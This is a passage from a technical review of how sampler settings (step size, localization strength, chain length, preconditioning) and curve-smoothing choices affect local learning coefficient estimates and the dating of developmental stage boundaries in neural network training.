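| 10,000 | 100,000 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1×10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 0.005 |
| 1 million | 1,000,000 | 5×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 0.0025 |
| 10 million | 1,000,000 | 2×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 0.001 |
| 100 million | 1,000,000 | 2×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 0.001 |

The step size falls by a factor of 25 from top to bottom. Lau and colleagues insist that researchers must tune the settings separately for each model size, because larger models tend to need smaller steps and therefore longer chains. But part of the drop comes from the larger dataset, which grows tenfold between the second and third rows and raises nβ from about 8,700 to 72,400. At equal curvature, this alone lowers the largest stable step by a factor of 8.3, more than the actual fivefold cut. The effect of model size is clearer from the third row down, where n stays the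 same and the step size falls by another factor of five as the networks become wider and deeper.

The chains don't get longer over those last four rows, so they travel less far as the steps shrink. In the largest networks, 1/(εk) is 1,000 while γ is 1. A parameter with no effect on the loss would drift only about 0.03 from the checkpoint, although the localization term alone would eventually let it drift about 1. The value of γ therefore made almost no difference. The estimates still matched the known LLCs, presumably because most of the directions that affected them were steep enough for the chains to settle before they ended.

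The same researchers' language model, a two-layer transformer with 3.3 million parameters, is at the other extreme. With ε = 0.001, k = 200 steps and γ = 100, 1/(εk) is 5, far below γ, so localization sets the cutoff and the chain settles within a few dozen steps. Success on the linear networks is therefore very weak evidence that γ = 100 suits the transformer.

The transformer's step size ε is 20,000 times larger than that of the linear networks with a million parameters, but its nβ is only about 22, and the product of ε and nβ differs by only a factor of six. Copying a step size from one study to another without its nβ could easily make every chain diverge or barely move.

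In one case, estimates from chains too short to give accurate values may still have marked the right stage boundaries. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* tracked a linear network through training using short chains, with 1/(εk) equal to 10,000. The estimate still rose each time the network moved to a new saddle point and learned another component. This was an easy test of timing because the changes were abrupt and also visible in the training loss.

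### Acceptance probability as a check on the step size

Since usable step sizes vary so much, Lau and colleagues recommend tuning ε by the acceptance probability of the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), the full-gradient sampler they compare with SGLD. MALA proposes a step, then accepts or rejects it with a probability that compensates for the error of a finite step. SGLD takes every step, but a researcher can still calculate how likely MALA would have been to accept it. Lau and colleagues suggest doing this for about one step in twenty and tuning ε until the average is between 0.90 and 0.95.

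Their advice on what to do outside that range appears to be reversed. For values below 0.90, they recommend increasing the step size to avoid numerical error, and for values above 0.95 they recommend decreasing it to save computation. But low acceptance is a sign that the steps are too large, as the same appendix explains, and smaller steps require more computation. In the quadratic example, the logarithm of the acceptance ratio for a move from w to w′ is

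−(εa²/8) · (w′² − w²)

which tends to zero as ε shrinks, so acceptance rises towards 1. A researcher should therefore decrease ε when acceptance is low and may increase it when acceptance is high.

A difference in notation could cause a further error. The ε in their acceptance formula is half the ε in their SGLD update. A program that uses the same number in both would double the logarithm above, so a chain with a true acceptance of 0.95 would appear to have about 0.90, an error as large as the width of the target range.

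The acceptance target also implies different accuracy for models of different sizes, because errors from all directions accumulate in the acceptance ratio. For D directions with equal curvature, a rough calculation puts acceptance near 0.9 when εa is about D^(−1/3). With 1,000 directions, εa is 0.1 and the variance is 2.6% too large. With a million directions, εa is 0.01 and the error is only 0.25%, but the chain needs ten times as many steps to settle. Keeping acceptance constant as models grow therefore reduces step-size error, but it makes short-chain errors more likely unless the researcher also lengthens the chains.

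Lau and colleagues plotted the average acceptance for every linear network in their experiments. The values varied even within a size class, with a tail of low values that they take as a sign of unstable chains. They conclude that the right step size depends on more than model size, because local geometry differs between models and between points in the same model's parameter space. Differences within one model's parameter space matter most for a stage detector, since the checkpoints of a training run are different points in that space.

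A chain can have high acceptance and still be too short. In the first table, the direction with a = 1 would have an acceptance close to 1 even though it reached only 18% of its variance. Lau and colleagues recommend plotting the loss along the chain and adding steps until it stops rising. They warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a significant underestimate. Such a slope is hard to see in a short chain. Over the last 20 of the 200 steps, the a = 1 direction rises only from 16.5% to 18.1% of its final level, which minibatch noise could easily hide. Doubling the chain length is a more sensitive test, because it would raise that share to 33%.

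### Samplers that adjust the step for each parameter

Preconditioning, which gives each parameter its own step size, can ease the conflict between steep and flat directions. The RMSProp version of SGLD keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient and divides the step size by the square root of that average, so parameters with large gradients get smaller step sizes. In the quadratic example, with full gradients and weak localization, typical gradients grow as the square root of the curvature. Dividing by them reduces the ratio between steep and flat directions from 1,000 to about 32, and the chain in the earlier calculation from 16,000 steps to about 500.

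Lau and colleagues tested preconditioning in an extreme case. In a network of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged), dividing one layer's weights by a number and multiplying the next layer's by the same number leaves the function and the LLC unchanged but makes the loss far steeper in some directions than in others. They varied this number across eight orders of magnitude. When they adjusted the step sizes by hand to compensate, the LLC estimate stayed constant. The ordinary sampler would have needed impractically small steps.

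The noise has to change along with the step size. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* adjusts both, but the formula that Lau and colleagues print for the same experiment scales only the gradient and localization terms. A sampler that followed this formula literally would sample a different distribution.

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested preconditioning in the 2026 version of their benchmark, which compares five samplers on linear networks with known LLCs:

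- plain SGLD
- SGLD with RMSProp step sizes
- an Adam-like version, which also averages recent gradients
- SGHMC, which adds momentum
- SGNHT, which adds momentum and adjusts its friction automatically

Each sampler ran for 50,000 steps on 100 learning problems per size class, with a million examples and γ = 1. The researchers discarded the first 90% of each chain. They varied the step size and recorded the relative error and the share of runs that failed numerically.

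Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size. For plain SGLD, however, a significant share of runs failed at the step sizes where the average error was near zero, and that average excludes the failed runs. The RMSProp and Adam versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between networks. Their advantage was clear at 1 million and 10 million parameters, narrower at 100 million and less certain at 100,000. Hitchcock and Hoogland suggest that the best sampler may depend on the scale of the problem, which would mean that choosing a sampler on a small testbed can lead to the wrong choice for larger models.

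In the larger networks, the RMSProp and Adam versions also had better order preservation rates over a wider range of step sizes. They ranked networks well even at step sizes too small to give accurate estimates, which short chains would explain if they lowered all the estimates by a similar proportion.

### Errors that depend on degeneracy

The benchmark's optimal parameters are either "special", meaning the most degenerate that fit the target, or "generic", which are usually less degenerate. All five samplers gave more variable estimates at special parameters. Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic parameters and too low at special ones. Larger steps didn't fix this and mostly caused more runs to fail. The RMSProp and Adam versions overestimated at generic parameters and did so much less, if at all, at special ones. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this pattern. It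 may arise because their RMSProp procedure leaves out a correction term needed when the step size depends on the chain's position.

Different step sizes can't explain these differences. The researchers tuned the step size separately for each kind of parameter, but got the same value for both with every sampler except SGHMC.

SGLD and RMSProp err at opposite ends of the range, but both errors widen the estimated gap between degenerate and less degenerate parameters. If the same happened during training, either sampler would exaggerate a rise in the LLC. A peak could stay in place while the slopes around it became steeper, and a rule that places a stage boundary where the curve flattens would then place it later. The two samplers could also give different boundaries even if both ranked all checkpoints correctly.

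This comparison used networks of at most about 10,000 parameters, because finding the true LLC at generic parameters takes too much compute in larger ones. At that size, SGHMC and SGNHT performed best at both generic and special parameters. The preconditioned samplers performed better than these two in larger networks, but only special parameters were available there.

### A check on attention heads

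Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried plain and RMSProp SGLD on a real training run. They trained a four-layer transformer on ordinary text for 75,000 steps and estimated the LLC of individual attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. The sampler varied only the weights of the head being measured. They repeated the measurements with step sizes of 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003, a 30-fold range.

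Hitchcock and Hoogland present results for one head in the third layer. With plain SGLD, the curves over training changed with the step size. RMSProp gave consistent curves over a wider range of step sizes, with fewer sudden spikes in the loss. When the step was too large, RMSProp produced invalid numbers, which they count as an advantage because the failure is visible. Plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values without any clear warning. The Adam version also lacked a visible failure in the linear networks, where its accuracy declined gradually and the problem was barely visible in its loss traces.

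This is the most direct evidence in the benchmark that the step size can change the shape of an LLC curve, and not only its height, in a language model. It comes from a single displayed head, and the experiment measured consistency rather than accuracy because it had no true values for comparison. The consistent RMSProp curves could still share a bias that varies with degeneracy, as the linear networks suggest. Hitchcock and Hoogland also did not date any stage boundaries, so how far the boundaries shift between step sizes remains unmeasured. Measuring the shift would take little computation, because each curve took about 15 minutes on one TPU (a specialized AI processor) and all the curves together took roughly two hours.

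## One sampler setting for a whole run, or a new one at each checkpoint

The curvature around a network changes during training, so a sampler setting that works at one checkpoint can fail at another. Hoogland and colleagues swept over settings on final checkpoints, then tested the result on some earlier ones, because chains that behave well at the end of training may diverge earlier, where the geometry is more complex. When a setting fails at some checkpoints, keeping it for the whole run makes the checkpoints comparable, but some estimates will come from unhealthy chains. Choosing a new setting wherever the old one fails keeps the chains healthy, but a change in the estimate may then come from the setting rather than the model.

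Cullen and colleagues repeatedly estimated the LLC of one trained model, varying only γ and the step size, and the results differed by orders of magnitude. They conclude that estimates can be compared only if the settings stay constant.

### A jump without a change in the model

In the quadratic example, the estimate is ½ · nβh/(nβh + γ). Suppose the model has stopped changing and nβh stays at 30, but the researcher raises γ from 10 to 100 partway through the run to stop chains from escaping. The estimate for each direction falls from 0.375 to 0.115. With 200 such directions, the curve drops from 75 to 23 between two neighbouring checkpoints, and a changepoint algorithm would very likely mark a boundary there.

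If the curvature is growing, changing γ moves the estimate to the value it would have had earlier or later in training under the old γ. In the earlier example with 1% growth per training step, lowering γ from 100 to 10 at step 900 raises the estimate from 0.10 to 0.35, as much as 230 more steps of training would. Even lowering γ from 10 to 8 has the same effect as 22 more steps. Re-tuning can also hide growth, because the estimate stays constant if the researcher increases γ in proportion to the curvature.

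The step size ε and the chain length are safer to change, because they only affect how accurately the sampler draws from the distribution that γ and nβ define. At εa = 0.2, halving the step size of a long chain lowers the estimate by about 2.6%. A reasonable compromise is therefore to fix γ and nβ for the whole run and adjust only ε and the chain length. This requires long enough chains at every checkpoint, since a short chain of k steps adds its own cutoff at 1/(εk).

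### Uniform and group-specific settings in a toy model

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* allows a comparison of the two approaches. Its model compresses six features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. At the model's known critical points, the vectors representing the features form a polygon with four, five or six corners. Training often pauses near one critical point before moving to another with lower loss.

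The researchers used one sampler setting (ε = 0.001, γ = 1 and 500 steps) to estimate the LLC along 400 training runs, because they couldn't predict which critical points a run would visit. The estimates were negative at some high-loss critical points, where chains had escaped. They were still in the correct order, with higher values at less degenerate points.

They used the hand-chosen step sizes, one for each group of three points with similar loss, in a separate set of estimates at the critical points themselves. For these estimates, they also lowered γ to 0.1 and lengthened the chains to 10,000 steps. They ran ten chains from each point and discarded any chain in which more than 5% of samples had lower loss than the starting point. In the table below, a corner is inactive if the network always outputs zero for its feature. The last column follows from the step size and chain length.

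| Critical points, from high to low loss | Estimated LLCs | Step size ε | 1/(εk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four corners, all inactive | 0.0, 0.5, 1.0 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 200 |
| Four corners, three inactive | 1.0, 1.6, 1.9 | 1×10⁻⁶ | 100 |
| Four corners, two inactive | 1.7, 2.1, 2.6 | 1×10⁻⁶ | 100 |
| Four corners, one inactive | 3.0, 3.4, 4.1 | 5×10⁻⁶ | 20 |
| Four corners, none inactive | 5.3, 5.8, 6.2 | 1×10⁻⁵ | 10 |
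| Five or six corners | 7.7, 9.9, 9.0 | 5×10⁻⁵ | 2 |

None of these estimates is negative. In the last row, the theoretical values are 7, 8.5 and 8.5, so the estimates are 6% to 17% too high. The researchers had no theoretical values for the four-cornered points in this model, so the estimates for those points are plausible but unconfirmed. γ and the chain length changed along with the step size, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the step size.

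These settings would be risky for dating stages. The cutoff 1/(εk) falls from 200 to 2 down the table, so the chains at high-loss points were much less able to settle in flat directions, and part of the rise in the estimates may come from the settings. A researcher applying them to a training run would also have to choose the step size from the loss at each checkpoint. Every change of setting would then coincide with a drop in loss, and a boundary in the LLC curve would partly duplicate information already in the loss. The uniform setting may be better for timing despite its negative values, at least in a model whose stages are this abrupt.

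### One calibration run for many training runs

Lau and colleagues prioritized comparability when they trained the image model ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. To learn how the optimizer affects the LLC, they varied one optimizer setting, such as the learning rate, batch size or momentum, in each set of experiments. They chose the sampler settings using one calibration run per set, then kept them for every checkpoint of every training run in that set. For the learning-rate experiments, they used a step size of 2×10⁻⁷, a γ of 1 and chains of 3,000 steps, of which they kept the last 10%. The learning rates ranged from 0.005 to 0.2, with five random seeds per configuration.

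Constant settings remove one source of differences, but the error can still vary. With these chains, 1/(εk) is about 1,700, so chain length limits the estimate far more than γ does. If one learning rate leads to a flatter region than another, the same short chains will underestimate the LLC by a larger proportion in the flatter region.

A similar ambiguity arises in the linear-network experiments of *Dead-Direction Signatures* (Shirodkar and Narayanan, 2026), which used one fixed sampler setting for 24 combinations of hidden width and rank. The theoretical learning coefficient is 200 for all sufficiently wide networks in the sweep, but the LLC estimates drifted. Shirodkar and Narayanan attribute the drift to a real difference between the LLC at the parameter they tested and the theoretical coefficient, which describes the model as a whole. A sampler error that varies with width could also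 produce a drift, and the estimates alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

The loss function also has to stay the same. When Lau and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on large weights, they left the penalty out of the loss they used for sampling. This gave all runs a common loss, but a network trained with the penalty may not be at a minimum of the loss without it, which makes negative estimates more likely. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes a loss that avoids this problem. It depends on two adjustable numbers, but its global minima are the same whenever both are between 0 and 1. The researchers can therefore compare models trained with different values by estimating every LLC with one fixed version of the loss.

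### What removing failed estimates does to a boundary

Lau and colleagues didn't tune the sampler for each ResNet18 run, so they expected some negative estimates and divergent chains, which they removed by hand. They report that these were too rare to change the curves and only widened the error bars. That is reassuring for comparing whole curves, as they did, but a stage boundary can depend on a few checkpoints.

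Failures are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Chains may escape most often just before a transition, in which case removing the resulting negative estimates would discard the data most useful for detecting it. In a single run with checkpoints every 1,000 steps, losing the checkpoint at a peak moves the apparent peak by at least 1,000 steps.

Averaging over several runs doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the LLC jumps from 100 to 160 in five runs, at steps 3,000, 4,000, 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000, and a detector places the boundary at the first checkpoint where the average reaches 130. With all the data, the average is 124 at step 4,000 and 136 at step 5,000, so the boundary is at step 5,000. Now suppose the sampler fails in each run at the last checkpoint before its jump, and the researcher leaves the failed estimates out of the average. At step 4,000, this excludes the run that jumps at step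 5,000. Two of the remaining four runs have already jumped, so the average is 130 and the boundary moves 1,000 steps earlier. If the failures came just after each jump, excluding them would lower the average instead.

In this invented example, each run loses only one estimate. A study that dates boundaries should therefore mark the removed estimates on the curve and count them at each checkpoint. A cluster of failures may indicate a transition, but it could also mean that the settings are unsuitable at those checkpoints.

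### Requiring healthy chains at every selected checkpoint

Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, looked for a single setting that avoids such failures. They tracked susceptibilities, which measure how the average loss over the localized distribution responds to a small shift in the data. In one model, a transformer that learned to predict the motion of colliding particles, the susceptibility of the attention heads changed sign at about the time the model's loss on colliding particles fell rapidly. This gives some independent support for the timing.

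For each model, they swept the step size, nβ and γ at several checkpoints and inspected the loss along the chains. In a healthy chain, the loss rises above its value at the checkpoint and levels off into random oscillation around a stable mean. They rejected a setting if they saw any of these problems:

- large spikes in the loss
- a loss that did not level off
- significant autocorrelation, meaning that successive values were too closely related
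- independent chains that levelled off at different values

They extended the sweep until one setting gave healthy chains at every selected checkpoint. If they couldn't find one, they increased the number of steps or the minibatch size. They then ran the sampler at all checkpoints and inspected those chains too.

The selection criteria don't involve the susceptibility, so the researchers can't favour a setting because it produces the timing they expect. But several settings may pass, and they may give different boundaries. Hitchcock and colleagues did not study this systematically and leave the robustness of the selection procedure to future work. One simple test would be to keep every setting that passes and compare the resulting boundaries.

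A setting with a very large γ can also pass the criteria easily, because strong localization makes chains settle quickly and agree with one another. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) uses a γ of 10,000. The researchers ran the estimator five times at an early, a middle and a late checkpoint of one model, and the standard deviation was less than 5% of the mean. This is good evidence that the estimates are repeatable. However, a γ this large keeps each parameter within roughly 0.01 of its starting value, so the chains could agree closely on a badly biased estimate. In the quadratic example with nβ = 30 and h = 1, it gives an estimate of 0.0015, when the true value is 0.5. The researchers attribute their settings to the advice of Lau and colleagues, who suggest a γ between 1 and 10.

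### Ways to reduce the conflict

Tuning on early, middle and late checkpoints is the most direct remedy if one setting can work at all of them. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* plotted the LLC estimate against the step size ε for a small subset of runs and checkpoints, looking for a plateau, a range of step sizes over which the estimate stays nearly constant. Within that range, it chose the largest possible nβ and then, to keep the chains short, the largest ε. A single step size works for the whole run only if the plateaus at different checkpoints overlap.

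Longer chains widen the plateaus but can require much more computation. Suppose that a, the combined pull of the loss and the localization term, ranges from 10 to 1,000 at an early checkpoint and from 1 to 100 at a late one. The earlier rule sets the number of steps at 16 times the ratio of the largest a to the smallest, so each checkpoint needs about 1,600 steps if tuned separately. A shared step size has to cover the whole range from 1 to 1,000, which takes about 16,000 steps per checkpoint. Separate step sizes would therefore save 90% of the computation. If γ and nβ stayed fixed, switching between step sizes would cause a jump of at most roughly 10%, because the remaining errors are about 5% in either direction.

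If γ or nβ has to change, the researcher can measure several checkpoints with both the old and the new setting. This overlap shows the size of the jump, but the ratio between the two estimates can change during training. In the example with 1% growth, the estimate at γ = 10 is 9.0 times the estimate at γ = 100 at step 600, 3.6 times at step 900 and 1.2 times at step 1,200, so rescaling one curve by the ratio at the changeover would distort it elsewhere. It is safer to run the detector on each curve separately, place the changeover far from any suspected boundary, and extend the overlap if a boundary appears near it.

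Reusing the random seed addresses a different problem, the noise between neighbouring checkpoints. Hoogland and colleagues reset the seed before each estimate, so every checkpoint received the same sequence of minibatches and injected noise. Compared with using different seeds, this made the LLC curve smoother, most noticeably late in training, without changing its overall shape.

The smoothing occurs because successive estimates share much of their random error, which cancels when one is subtracted from the next. If two estimates each have a standard deviation of 10 and their errors are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of 14. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, it falls to 4.5. This makes slopes easier to measure, but it can make a wrong boundary look more certain. An error that would have appeared as jitter may become a slow drift because the same noise acts on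 a gradually changing geometry. Repeating the whole curve with several other seeds, each reused at every checkpoint, would show how far the noise can move a boundary. It would not reveal a bias caused by γ, the step size or the chain length, because that bias would be present in every curve.

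## From an LLC curve to dated boundaries: smoothing, tolerance and checkpoint spacing

Once the sampler has estimated the LLC at every checkpoint, a separate rule has to turn the curve into dates. Hoogland and colleagues place stage boundaries at plateaus, where the LLC briefly stops changing. The idea comes from Bayesian statistics, where the most probable region of parameters can switch, as data grows, from one with a low LLC to one with a higher LLC and a lower loss. The researchers expect something similar in training, but with gradual changes separated by short pauses. They add that nobody yet understands how the Bayesian process relates to ordinary training.

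### The procedure

The rule has four steps:

1. Estimate the LLC at each checkpoint.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the estimates. This statistical method draws a smooth curve through noisy points.
3. Calculate the slope of the smooth curve with respect to the logarithm of the training step.
4. Mark a boundary wherever the slope is zero, and also wherever its size reaches a local minimum below a chosen tolerance.

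The rule needs a tolerance because some plateaus are only slowdowns. The slope passes through zero at a peak or a trough, but between two rises it may only become small. The tolerance sets how small the slope must be to count as a plateau. Requiring a local minimum stops the rule from marking several neighbouring checkpoints on the same plateau.

Hoogland and colleagues list four choices that affect the result: the interval between checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, linear or logarithmic time, and the tolerance. Once these are fixed, the rule runs without human judgement, so the dates are reproducible, but only by someone who knows the settings. The latest version of the study describes the smoothing as light and the tolerance as small but gives no number for either. Nor does the first version, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024).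 The code repository, which Timaeus published as *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Leanring* (sic), includes data and notebooks for regenerating the figures, but its instructions don't state the two values.

### Which boundaries depend on the tolerance

The study applies the rule to the two-layer language model described earlier, whose stages the researchers call LM1 to LM5, and to a transformer with about 50,000 parameters, trained for 500,000 steps on regression problems. In each problem, the transformer sees up to eight inputs with noisy outputs from a random linear function and has to predict the outputs. In stage LR1 it learns to predict zero, the best guess without any examples. In LR2 it learns to use the examples. During LR3 and LR4 it keeps improving on typical problems but gets worse on unusually large inputs. The researchers found no significant change in LR5 or LM5.

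The change in the LLC over each stage shows what kind of point separates that stage from the next. The last column gives dates from a second detector, discussed below.

| Model | Boundary (step) | LLC change before | LLC change after | Kind of point | Second detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 900 | +26.4 | +22.5 | slowdown | none |
| Language | 6,500 | +22.5 | −1.57 | peak | 7,000 |
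| Language | 8,500 | −1.57 | +8.62 | trough | none |
| Language | 17,000 | +8.62 | +1.77 | slowdown | 17,700 |
| Regression | 1,000 | +21.4 | +149 | slowdown | 2,500 |
| Regression | 40,000 | +149 | −12.3 | peak | 34,500 |
| Regression | 126,000 | −12.3 | −44.1 | slowdown | 106,100 |
| Regression | 320,000 | −44.1 | +3.56 | trough | none |

Four of the eight boundaries are slowdowns, so a strict enough tolerance would remove them, unless a small wiggle that the net changes don't show brings the slope to exactly zero. Changing the tolerance doesn't move the boundaries that remain, because each is dated to the point where the slope is smallest.

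A looser tolerance adds boundaries. In the first version of the study, Hoogland and colleagues relaxed it for the regression model and found four more candidates, at steps 7,500, 23,000, 80,000 and 220,000, which doubled the number of boundaries. The new candidates could be real. At about step 23,000, for example, the model stopped getting better at using the later examples in a problem but continued to improve on the early ones. But the researchers tracked many features of the model, which makes it easier to find some change near any given step. The tolerance is probably best seen as setting how finely the detector divides training, since there is no known number of stages to tune it against.

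A slope tolerance is also sensitive to the scale of the LLC estimates. Suppose the slope at a slowdown is 1.3 times the tolerance, so the rule places no boundary there. If another sampler setting lowers every LLC estimate by 30%, the slope falls to 0.91 times the tolerance and the rule adds a boundary.

The boundary at step 900 is a slowdown, but it has good independent support. At about that step, the language model's predictions come closest to the frequencies of word pairs in the training text. Removing its information about word positions, which made almost no difference before, also starts to hurt its performance. However, the plateau may be prominent partly because the researchers cut the vocabulary from about 50,000 tokens to 5,000. They suggest that a larger vocabulary would make each pair of tokens rarer. A tolerance that finds this boundary could therefore miss it in a model with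 an ordinary vocabulary.

A one-layer version of the language model showed the same changes in behaviour, also at step 900. But its LLC fell between steps 400 and 900, so step 900 was a trough and became the second boundary instead of the first. The researchers did not investigate the fall closely. They had set the step size ε and the localization strength γ three times as high as for the two-layer model, so the extra boundary could come from the architecture or from the sampler.

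### Linear or logarithmic time

Hoogland and colleagues use logarithmic time because the LLC changes more slowly as training goes on. In linear time, the average slope falls from 0.0040 per step in LM2 to 0.0010 in LM4. In logarithmic time, it is nearly the same, at 11.4 and 12.4 per unit of the natural logarithm. A single tolerance is therefore about equally strict in both stages, whereas in linear time it would be easier to meet later in training.

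The choice has no effect on the date of an exact zero. By the chain rule,

dλ/d(ln t) = t · dλ/dt

and since t is positive, one slope is zero exactly when the other is. The peaks and troughs in the table would keep their dates on either scale, provided the smoothed curve stayed the same.

Slowdowns do move. Consider an invented curve that always rises, with a slope in linear time proportional to

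10⁷ + (t − 6,500)²

The slope is smallest at step 6,500. In logarithmic time it is multiplied by t, and setting the derivative of the product to zero gives

3t² − 26,000t + 52,250,000 = 0

The solutions are step 3,167, where the logarithmic slope has a local maximum, and step 5,500, where it has its local minimum. The same curve thus gives a boundary 1,000 steps earlier in logarithmic time. (The language model's real boundary at step 6,500 is a peak, so this shift doesn't apply to it.)

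Logarithmic time also makes the plateau shallower. In linear time, the slope at the minimum is less than half its value at step 3,167. In logarithmic time, the slope's minimum is only about 10% below its maximum, so a little noise could hide it. If the constant were 1.5×10⁷ instead of 10⁷, the logarithmic slope would have no local minimum and the boundary would disappear at any tolerance.

Multiplying by t always moves the minimum earlier, because t is still growing where the linear slope reaches its minimum. For slopes with this quadratic shape, the logarithmic date is at least two-thirds of the linear one. The slowdown at step 17,000 could therefore fall as late as step 25,500 in linear time, and the one at step 900 as late as step 1,350. The true shifts depend on the shape of the measured curve and may be much smaller.

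### How smoothing merges boundaries

Smoothing can move even an exact zero. The language model's LLC falls by 1.57 between its peak at step 6,500 and its trough at step 8,500. To see what smoothing would do to this dip, assume that the curve around it is a cubic, and replace each value by an average with Gaussian weights of standard deviation s. The turning points then move to

7,500 ± √(1,000² − s²)

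The table below uses the measured dates and the measured depth of the dip, but the shape and the smoothing widths are invented.

| Smoothing width s (steps) | Peak | Trough | Depth of dip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,500 | 8,500 | 1.57 |
| 600 | 6,700 | 8,300 | 0.80 |
| 800 | 6,900 | 8,100 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 7,500 | 7,500 | 0 |

At a smoothing width of 1,000 steps, or ten checkpoints at the usual spacing, the peak and trough merge. With more smoothing, the curve rises throughout, but still slowly near step 7,500. A detector with a loose tolerance could report a single boundary there, where the original curve was falling fastest, and miss the stage between the two real boundaries.

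Like a moving average, a Gaussian process pulls nearby turning points together when its smoothing is strong. Its smoothing width can be constant in steps or in the logarithm of the step. A width that is constant in the logarithm covers more steps later in training, so it is more likely to merge late boundaries than early ones the same number of steps apart.

Smoothing also affects slowdowns. In the earlier example, smoothing with width s adds s² to the constant 10⁷, which makes the plateau less flat. The linear date stays at step 6,500. The logarithmic date moves from step 5,500 to about step 5,115 at a width of 1,500 steps, and the logarithmic boundary disappears at a width of just over 2,000.

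Yet a detector that uses slopes can hardly work without smoothing. Suppose, for illustration, that each LLC estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. For checkpoints 100 steps apart, the slope in logarithmic time between two neighbours then has an error of about 13 at step 900 and 240 at step 17,000. The error grows because 100 steps cover less of the logarithmic scale later in training. The average slope in LM2 and LM4 is only about 12, so noise would hide the later boundaries in the raw slopes.

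Pooling the roughly 35 checkpoints within 10% of step 17,000 would reduce the error there to about 3. That is small enough to see the rise in LM4, but too large to detect the average slope in LM5, which is 1.6. Hoogland and colleagues similarly say that LM5 might contain further stages, but that their late estimates are too noisy to support any conclusion.

### What checkpoint spacing does to a date

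The researchers saved the language model every 10 steps but did most of their analysis on every tenth checkpoint, so the boundary dates are at best accurate to the nearest 100 steps. A spacing of 100 steps is 11% of the date for a boundary at step 900, but only 0.6% for one at step 17,000.

The regression model had 190 checkpoints, 100 evenly spaced and 90 logarithmically spaced. Near step 1,000, the logarithmic checkpoints are roughly 15% apart, so a boundary there could be off by 100 steps or so even if the LLC curve were exact. The evenly spaced checkpoints are about 5,000 steps apart, which is a gap of 1.6% near step 320,000. Mixing the two spacings avoids very large gaps at either end of training, but it also gives the smoothing more points in some periods than in others.

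The uncertainty is at least as large as these gaps, because a curve is nearly flat around its peak. In the cubic example without smoothing, the LLC stays within 0.35 of its maximum for 500 steps on either side of step 6,500. An error that small, a fraction of a percent of the LLC, could make a checkpoint hundreds of steps away look like the peak. Analysing all the saved checkpoints would help if it averaged out random errors, but would not remove an error that neighbouring estimates share. A published date should come with a range that reflects both the checkpoint spacing and the noise.

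### Agreement between training runs

Hoogland and colleagues trained each model five times, each time with different initial parameters and a different order of training data. Stages LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five language models, and in three of them the rule divided LM5 further. All five regression models showed LR1 to LR5, with variation the researchers call remarkably low.

The recurrence of LM3 is the most informative result. A fall of 1.57 in one run could easily be noise, but random errors would be unlikely to produce a similar fall at a similar point in five runs. The extra divisions of LM5 are less convincing because they appear in some runs but not others, as false boundaries would.

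The last boundary of the regression model is between these two cases. After step 320,000 the LLC rises by only 3.56, while repeated estimates of the same curve with different sampler seeds have an average standard deviation of 4.2. The first version of the study lists step 320,000 as a near-plateau, although the slope must be exactly zero at some point when a curve changes from falling to rising. The stage contains dozens of checkpoints and appears in all five runs, so the levelling-off is probably real, but its exact date is less certain.

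Agreement between runs does not show that the dates would stay the same under different settings. In the cubic example, a smoothing width of 600 steps puts the peak 200 steps too late, and five runs with the same curve would all give the same wrong date. To test the settings, a researcher would have to keep the curves fixed and vary the smoothing, tolerance, time scale and subset of checkpoints. Hoogland and colleagues report one such variation, the looser tolerance for the regression model. A fuller test would take little compute because it needs no new sampling.

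### Agreement with other detectors

The second detector in the first version of the study, essential dynamics, records the model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs at each checkpoint. It reduces these outputs to three dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, so that training traces a curve in space. The detector looks for times when the curve turns sharply, or seems to orbit a fixed point, in all three two-dimensional views at once.

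Its two dates for the language model are 4% and 8% later than the matching LLC boundaries. The agreement is weaker for the regression model, where its dates range from 16% earlier to 2.5 times later, and it finds another event at step 168,900 that matches no LLC boundary. Neither detector is a reference for the other, because outputs and degeneracy need not change at the same time. The comparison supports the order of the main stages better than their exact dates.

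This detector also depends on smoothing and checkpoint spacing. For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the curve with a Gaussian kernel whose standard deviation grew from 50 to 160 by step 30,000. They warn that widely spaced checkpoints can produce spurious sharp corners. An earlier study of language models by Catherine Olsson and colleagues appears to show one, but Hoogland and colleagues found a smooth bend when they used more checkpoints. They also warn that a random walk can produce turning points in this kind of plot, so they require a feature to appear in every view.

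The Hessian comparison from the section on localization strength covers only the regression model. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues on a batch of 1,024 samples. The curvature fell from about step 20,000 to about step 120,000 and then rose, while the LLC kept falling until step 320,000. In the latest version of the study, they conclude that the Hessian statistics miss three of the four LLC boundaries. The test loss does better, clearly showing the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000.

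The first version describes the same pattern in the curvature but says that the Hessian misses two boundaries. The count evidently depends on how close two features must be to count as a match, and neither version gives a rule. The turn at step 120,000 is within 5% of the LLC boundary at step 126,000, but the turn at step 20,000 comes at half the step number of the nearest LLC boundary. The evidence that the two statistics follow different courses is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact count of missed boundaries.

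## Changepoint penalties, windows and alarm thresholds

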